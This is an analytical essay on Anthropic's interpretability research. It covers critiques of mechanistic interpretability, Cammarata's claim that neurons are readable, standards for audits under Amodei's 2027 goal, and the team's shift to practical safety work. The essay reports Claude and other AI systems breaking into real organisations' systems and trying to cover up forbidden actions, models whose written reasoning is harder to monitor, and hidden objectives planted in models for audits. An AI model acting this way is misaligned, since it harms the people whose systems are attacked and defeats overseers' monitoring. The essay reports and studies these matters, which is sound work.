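Dan Hendrycks, head of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott objected to the goal itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compared large models to complex systems such as the weather and the human mind, which meteorologists and psychologists study through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons.

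The comparison with meteorology is a weaker objection than it looks. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because physicists have worked out how air behaves in bulk and can check that theory in simple cases. Nobody has an equivalent theory for language models. Olah argued for studying small circuits first because they would provide a way to check such higher-level claims.

Hendrycks and Hiscott made a better argument, based on compression. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured everything the model did, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. The explanation must therefore leave a lot out, and what it leaves out will be the rare cases, where dangers often arise.

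The argument from compression applies to a summary of the whole model, so it does not rule out audits of particular behaviour. A researcher can trace why a model gave one answer without explaining all its others, just as a programmer can find a bug without memorising an entire program. The argument is a much more serious objection to Olah's North Star, because a guarantee about every situation has to cover the rare cases too.

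The two critics also described the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". For example, one kind of saliency map hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried other sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

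Some of these examples are not failures of mechanistic interpretability, since a saliency map does not try to explain a model's computation. Anthropic had also applied the random-weights check to its first large dictionary, and the richer features disappeared, as they should. But the BERT and Chinchilla cases do show that an explanation may hold only for the examples it was based on. The verdict on practical returns is now somewhat out of date, because in 2026 Anthropic's researchers used explanations from a natural language autoencoder to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data.

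Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a quality such as honesty, then measure or adjust it directly. Hendrycks had helped to develop this approach, so he was not a neutral judge. Its weakness, like that of a probe, is that researchers must decide in advance what to look for. But the critics could fairly point out that natural language autoencoders, one of Anthropic's most useful audit tools of 2026, also describe a whole activation without identifying any circuits, which makes them closer to representation engineering than to the programme of 2021.

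### Were the neurons readable all along?

Both the team and its critics had accepted that individual neurons are mostly unreadable. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called a working hypothesis. He argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition and could study most neurons directly. Cammarata had worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and was now at Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested.

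One neuron in InceptionV1 had become famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Cammarata looked at the original pictures again for a single feature they might share, he saw a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata also reconsidered the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. It was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah had published, and the only one he ever saw. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the mixture, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

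He then retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new one 99% to 100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but he did not find them combining unrelated things to save space the way the toy models of 2022 had.

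Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", strings of computer code and some Bengali. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's explanation that he found "pr" words in both after decoding the code and translating the Bengali.

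Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in such a model can be positive or negative, and he treats these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models. Hindustan Times also reports a recheck of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata's project had interpreted only 1.7% of them. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

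Some independent evidence supports working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. Researchers may therefore not need a second network to get a compact circuit, but the result does not show that a person can understand every neuron in it.

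### How convincing is the evidence?

Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees outside the field. One, who posts as roon, thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, in his hopeful Hyperdimensional essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

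Nanda thought Cammarata's definition of one job was too loose and that several of his examples still looked mixed. Cammarata acknowledged that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what the reader counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He wanted readers to treat the percentage as a rough guide, and nearly left it out.

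For the same reason, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi pointed out. The models, tools and standards all differ. The recheck of GPT-2 XL at least uses the same model. With 500 neurons, its 70% figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, but a stricter reader could lower it by much more.

Hindsight is also a danger, because a determined person with a capable AI assistant may be able to find a common theme in almost any set of examples. Cammarata's V shape is partly protected against this because it predicts which new pictures the neuron should respond to. A good control for language models would be to mix the examples for two unrelated neurons and give them to the same tools. If the tools often found a single theme in these mixtures too, the 90% would mean much less.

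Even if the figure is right, it doesn't by itself disprove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron with several meanings from a network with more features than neurons, and neurons can have several meanings for other reasons. This supports Cammarata's complaint that researchers inferred too much from a few strange neurons. But it also weakens his own conclusion, because a network whose neurons each appear to have one meaning could still store other features in overlapping combinations of those neurons.

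Nanda objected that neurons that seem harmless individually could be dangerous in combination. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a dangerous computation could involve many more than two neurons. Cammarata expects the work to become easier as researchers explain more neurons, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could mean. He calls the idea that this might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative".

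Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, would also benefit commercially if customers believed that networks were readable. However, Cammarata was criticising ideas he had helped to make popular. When the essay appeared, the technical paper that should let others examine the language-model results was not yet out.

### What it would mean for the work on sparse autoencoders

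If Cammarata is right, Anthropic's team spent several years building an expensive workaround for a problem that was much smaller than it seemed. The 2021 plan to start with the neurons and their connections would have been sound. The gap between the features Anthropic had found and those Claude contained would also matter less, because anyone with access to the weights can list all of a model's neurons from the start, whereas nobody knows how many features it has.

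That doesn't mean the team should have known better. Cammarata reread GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, which researchers did not have in 2022 or 2023. Even if the neurons were readable in principle, researchers then may not have been able to read them at the necessary scale. Also, in the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, no neuron matched the feature for Arabic script, though a network with only 512 neurons may be an unusually bad guide to large ones.

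Much of the work would keep its value even if the superposition theory were wrong. The researchers who suppressed Claude's awareness of being tested needed directions that changed its behaviour, regardless of whether superposition explained them. Linear probes, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens don't depend on the theory either. The main loss would be the time and computing power that Anthropic and other organisations spent on ever larger dictionaries in the hope of a complete list of features.

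### How close is the goal for 2027?

Amodei wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Judging whether it can requires defining "most", which refers to how many different problems the tools can find, and "reliably", which refers to how often they find the same one. A reasonable test would count a problem as detected if at least nine out of ten independent audits found it, and would require this for more than half of the problems.

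Outside groups could plant the problems in copies of a model, if they planted enough different ones. If Anthropic detected 15 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%, so 20 is about the smallest number that could support a claim that it detects most problems. Other teams should audit the same models without interpretability tools, because otherwise the result might only show that Anthropic has good auditors.

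The test also has to limit false alarms. Suppose auditors investigate 100 suspicions about a model, of which five are true. If they confirm 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 10% of the rest, they will report about 14 problems, two thirds of them false. If they wrongly confirm 1% instead, about one report in six will be false. A company could justify delaying a release over a warning of that quality, so 1% seems a sensible limit for the false-alarm rate.

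Problems that nobody has anticipated are the hardest to include, because nobody knows how many there are. The method ecologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately, and one finds 20 problems while the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams found 25 and missed about five. This estimate would be better than none, but it will be too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find, as deliberate deception might be.

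The published results fall well short of this standard. The 2025 exercise had only one hidden objective to find, and the successful teams did not rely on interpretability alone. In the 2026 version, agents with a natural language autoencoder and no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. These success rates do not measure how often the same auditors would report a problem in a model that has none.

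Individual features have a similar problem. When a feature is active, researchers can check whether the concept is in the text. Detection depends on how often the feature is inactive when the concept is present, which is much harder to measure. In 2024 three of Anthropic's researchers tried to do so by having Claude search 160,000 short passages for each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give a result. For the other three, they found some evidence that a broad topic is split across several features, so an auditor who watches only one may miss part of the topic.

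Google DeepMind came closest to the standard with a linear probe that reached an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers knew exactly what they were looking for and had thousands of examples of it. If Anthropic counts probes as interpretability, it might be able to claim by the end of 2027 that it can detect many of the problems it can already describe. Cammarata's percentages don't yet support that claim, because they measure how many neurons he can explain, not how many faults an auditor would catch.

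For hidden problems that an auditor cannot describe in advance, the best comparable success rate would have to rise six- or sevenfold in about a year, and would have to hold across at least 20 kinds of flaw instead of one. Progress that fast is possible, but nothing published so far suggests that it is likely.

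## How did launches and incidents change what the team works on?

In its first years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely. By December 2026, it prioritised research that could make models safer immediately or within 18 months. Frequent launches gave the team more models to audit, and serious misbehaviour by Claude raised questions it had to address before it had a full theory. But incidents are only part of the explanation, because the change seems to have begun before Anthropic disclosed the worst ones, and Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025.

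### The new priorities

In his December 2026 update, Lindsey described the old agenda as an attempt to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts and working out how they interact. Olah had described this programme of features and circuits in 2021. Over the past year, the team had turned to research that it thought likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

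The team also still does some basic science. Lindsey mentioned new research that describes a model's thinking "at different levels of abstraction". Such descriptions range from low-level circuits to high-level statements like "the model suspects a test", which an auditor can use without knowing which features produce the suspicion. In 2023 Olah wanted to understand small circuits first, so that researchers would have a way to check high-level claims. The team now works on high-level descriptions while most circuits are still unknown.

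Lindsey's most general reason was that people working on the safety of current models need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and deployment, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. These uses have very different timetables. An explanation of past behaviour can take weeks, but a monitor has to keep up with the model, and a prediction is most useful before an expensive training run begins.

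Another reason was that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and its written reasoning reveals this in 90 of those cases. A monitor that catches 95% of the visible cases will report about 86. If the next model also misbehaves 100 times but its reasoning reveals only 60 cases, the same monitor will report 57, even though it still catches 95% of the visible cases.

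Neither company's finding shows that a model is concealing bad behaviour, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might still write down anything it plans to do. But if Anthropic waited for proof of concealment, it would have no other monitor ready when it came. Lindsey therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. This favours methods that need little compute, such as probes. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on everything a model does would take far too much compute.

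The third reason was incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team had put a lot of work into investigating such cases. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability. He also wants the team to explain the causes in terms the public can understand.

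Anthropic has a greater stake in what these investigations find than it had in the results of its toy-model research. thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei answered in public. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that claim. An investigation should settle whether the fault lay in the test or in the model, and the first answer is much more comfortable for Anthropic.

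Lindsey also included the study of generalisation, or how a model applies what it learned in training to situations the training did not cover. This matters to developers because training can have unintended effects. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came to mention tests more often even though Anthropic had removed the training it suspected of teaching this. A team that could predict such effects might prevent a problem instead of discovering it in an audit.

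### Are features and circuits still part of the work?

The team still breaks networks into parts, but most of its recent projects have had a practical aim. In May 2026, Anthropic published a study by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of which features change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust them. They found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether adjusting it will have an effect. The study continues the old agenda of research on features and the links between them, and it could also save an auditor from trying thousands of features one at a time.

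The project that Anthropic reported in October improved the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. The original lens averages measurements from many positions in many texts and gives each the same weight, so a few very noisy positions can spoil the average. The new version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate table for each cluster. It then combines the tables using learned weights:

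J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₖJₖ

Suppose the correct value for one entry in the table is 1, and a good cluster gives 1 while a noisy one gives −3. Weighting the two equally gives −1, which has the wrong sign, but putting all the weight on the good cluster gives the correct value. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard bad clusters. The result is still one table per layer, so anyone who uses the old lens can switch directly to the new one. In the researchers' tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

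Anthropic also supported research on individual neurons, the units that the team had largely given up trying to read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons in openly available models could be useful for safety. A neuron in an MLP layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

neuron's contribution = activation × output vector

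If a neuron's output vector is (0.5, −1) and its activation is 2, it adds (1, −2). If its activation is zero, it adds nothing. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat each neuron as a steering vector that the context activates. To choose neurons for a task, they used the passages that activated each one most, an automatic description, and the words that the Jacobian lens gave for its output. Unlike sparse autoencoders and probes, neurons need no further training once the model is trained.

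The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap could also help an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model, by comparing each neuron in the retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They then examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who tested only the model's answers could easily have missed this.

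Some of this work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, as did the June project that made sparse autoencoders easier to use on conversations. The permanent staff may therefore have spent more of their time on audits and investigations while fellows continued some of the work on features and neurons. This is a guess, because Anthropic has not published how its researchers divide their time.

### Launches every few weeks

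Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's major launches were only weeks apart. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. The team's main results had appeared much further apart:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | *Towards Monosemanticity* | nearly 13 months |
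| *Towards Monosemanticity* | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 7½ months |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | *Circuit Tracing* | 10 months |
| *Circuit Tracing* | Natural language autoencoders | about 13 months |
| Natural language autoencoders | Jacobian lens | about 2 months |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | 21 days |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 48 days |

These are gaps between publications and between launches, so they don't measure how long any project or audit took. Researchers worked on several projects at once, and Anthropic can audit two models at the same time. A tool can also be useful before its paper appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before they published the method in May 2026. Even so, the company sometimes launched several models in the time that used to pass between research results.

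A short deadline affects which methods are worth using. In 2025 a researcher needed a few hours to understand an attribution graph for a short prompt, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. In 21 days, 15 of them working days, one person spending three hours per graph and eight hours a day could study 40 prompts and might expect a good explanation of ten. That may be enough to investigate a few strange answers, but it is far too few to survey a model's behaviour. The researcher would also need a transcoder for the new model before starting.

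Developers may also keep training a model while researchers audit it, so a tool built for one snapshot has to work on the next. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers checked that their autoencoder reconstructed the activations of several snapshots about equally well. Otherwise, a difference between two snapshots might only have meant that the autoencoder fit one of them poorly.

Launch audits differ from ordinary research mainly in how they handle ambiguous results. Olah's group had time to gather seven lines of evidence about neurons that detect curves, and could have continued for another year if it needed to. An auditor has to report what is known by the launch date. The system card for Opus 4.5, for instance, came out while the meaning of the model's "fraud/deception" feature was still unclear.

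Deadlines also help by making researchers use their tools on models and problems they did not choose, which makes it harder to report only the successes. For example, a researcher who has to explain why a new model answers English questions in Russian can't look for examples that the method explains well, as a researcher studying Haiku's rhymes can.

### How firm are the deadlines?

A failed or late audit matters only if Anthropic is willing to wait. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose safety milestones had helped frame the team's roadmap two years earlier. According to Calvin's list, the new version, the third, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about a model's risks.

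The new version relies on risk reports and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's safety plans. A roadmap can give a research team dates to work towards. But if Calvin is right, missing an interpretability date would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model, so the launch date could be the firmer deadline.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Lindsey's post, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

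Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others. This group is about 2% of the company's 5,300 employees, but more than five times the size of the interpretability team in 2024. Some of them may use interpretability for monitoring or alignment, though Amodei did not name it as one of the areas.

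Anthropic said it would assess how any significant new algorithm affects a model's safety and monitorability before using it in training. This change in procedure could matter more to Lindsey's team than the extra weeks, because a design that made models reason less in writing would be easiest to fix if the problem were found before training.

Tech Trenches was sceptical of the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when training began. Five weeks earlier, the company had also mentioned the delay in the registration statement for its share offering, which said the purpose was to protect the weights from theft. Security therefore seems to have been at least as important as alignment. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

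Anthropic still released the products that were about to go on sale. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing the pace of AI, and Fable 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A training run is easier to postpone than a launch because no customer is waiting for it. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. Earlier, it had held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei said this had probably erased much of a lead of several months. Safety work can therefore delay a release, but there is no public evidence that an interpretability finding caused any of these delays.

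Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research may continue during that time. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

### Google DeepMind changed course first

Researchers at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had given up ambitious goals for reverse engineering. It would instead look for ways to help with important safety problems in current models, and measure its progress on proxy tasks.

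A proxy task is a test that researchers can run now and that resembles something they will need to do later. One example is finding the objective that Anthropic hid in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody knows how to measure how much of a network a team understands, but researchers can count how often auditors find the hidden objective with and without a new tool. If the tool makes no difference, they learn this within weeks. However, the score could improve while researchers still cannot do the real task, for instance because planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones.

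*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two reasons for changing course at that point. Models had become much more capable, so researchers could test questions that had been out of reach. The team had also been disappointed, unsurprisingly after its poor results with sparse autoencoders that March. The researchers welcomed work outside mechanistic interpretability because they had found that their skills, tools and tastes were useful for other neglected problems. They urged colleagues in industry and universities to join them.

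Neither reason depended on a public incident. If another leading team changed direction without one, Anthropic's team might well have done the same. Lindsey dates his team's shift to roughly the year after DeepMind's announcement. The announcement may have influenced the team, since the field is small and Nanda once worked at Anthropic, but there is no published evidence that it did.

The two teams justified similar decisions differently. DeepMind's researchers said they had been disappointed, whereas Lindsey stressed how much other people now needed the work. Both explanations could be true of both teams, but Anthropic had promoted its interpretability research to the public, recruits and investors for years, so it had more reason to describe the change as a response to demand.

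A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended the older approach, arguing that the most important discoveries seldom come with a plan for how they will be useful. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and that requiring research to prove useful within ten years would have made them anxious and narrow. Lindsey's longer horizon is 18 months, much shorter than the ten years in this example.

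The argument is a good reason to let some people work without a deadline. It is a less convincing reason to spend most of a team's time on open-ended research, because it relies on Newton's example, and historians forget the people whose work led nowhere. Anthropic's team had also never worked entirely without a plan, since Olah had described from the beginning how fully understanding a model could show that it was safe.

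### Can a count of publications show the change?

Any shift in the team's priorities should leave some sign in its publications. No title on Anthropic's list of the team's work up to March 2024 names a safety task. Nearly all the research papers concern how networks represent or compute things. The list also includes *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay on why qualitative evidence may be more important in interpretability than in other fields.

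The table groups 15 of the team's publications from the next stage by main aim. These publications include individual items from the informal updates whose subject is clear, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a February 2025 Anthropic note on a method for comparing two models.

| Year | How networks work | Building or testing a tool | A safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity*; Olah's list of obstacles; *Reflections on Qualitative Research* | Testing how often features miss their concept | Detecting misuse of biology |
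| 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*; *Progress on Attention*; *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* | *Circuit Tracing*; *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* | none |
| 2026 | Which features change behaviour; the paper on the Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoders; turn-averaged autoencoders; the J++ lens | none |

Work on tools rises from one publication in five to three in five in 2026. That fits Lindsey's account, but the numbers are tiny and the selection is incomplete. Several publications could also be classified differently. The paper on the Jacobian lens introduces both a tool and a theory of how models think, and counting it as work on tools would raise the 2026 share from 60% to 80%.

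The last column is misleading. It is empty for 2025 and 2026, when the team did more safety work than ever. Anthropic published much of that work in system cards and incident reports, which are not in the table. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its system card was as long as a substantial paper. The paper on natural language autoencoders is listed as a tool, although many of its examples come from an audit.

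Counting publications also gives an informal note the same weight as *Circuit Tracing*, which has 27 authors. A count can support the claim that the team published more about tools, but it can't show how many people left the long-term agenda, or when. Anthropic has not published the records of staff time and computing power that would settle that.

### Did the bet mature, or did urgent work push it aside?

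On the more flattering interpretation, the team spent years on foundations and then used the resulting tools once they were good enough. If so, the tools should have been useful before the emergencies, and to some extent they were. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It disclosed only at the end of July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. If the team's priorities began to change around December 2025, as Lindsey's account suggests, those incidents can't have started the change, though they probably sped it up.

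Some of the most useful tools did not come from the original plan. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles turn a whole activation into words without identifying a circuit. The team's experience no doubt helped it build and check them, and an attribution graph supported one of the findings about Opus 4.6. But if the bet was that researchers would understand networks piece by piece and then apply that understanding, the shift to other methods is only partial evidence that it succeeded.

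The alternative explanation is that urgent work displaced the original goal. Lindsey's own reasons support this fairly well: models are becoming harder to monitor, Claude has misbehaved, and people need explanations. These would be reasons to redirect the team even if its tools were mediocre and the long-term agenda were going well. The agenda was also far from complete, since the team still lacked a good account of attention and any way to map a whole model.

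Astral Codex Ten has a less flattering explanation for the field as a whole, which is that the disappointments of 2024 and 2025 led researchers to stop looking for a single method that would explain everything and start again with a mixture of approaches. This fits DeepMind's account of itself. It probably also applies to Anthropic to some degree, because a team is more willing to put aside a long project for urgent work when the project has stalled.

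Urgent demand seems the best explanation for the timing of the shift, and the team could respond because it had usable tools. What it put aside depends on which version of the original goal is meant. Olah's North Star was a guarantee that a model would never deliberately do some harmful thing, and no research likely to pay off within 18 months will provide one. Amodei's goal, to detect most problems reliably by 2027, falls largely within the new horizon. A team that took his deadline seriously would have had to turn to practical tools at about this time even without the incidents.

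Whether that was wise depends on what kind of danger advanced AI poses. The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's strategy works only if careful operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence. Finding faults quickly and tracing their causes is the right work if Amodei is correct, but if Zvi is, the most important faults may be ones that only the slower research could have revealed.
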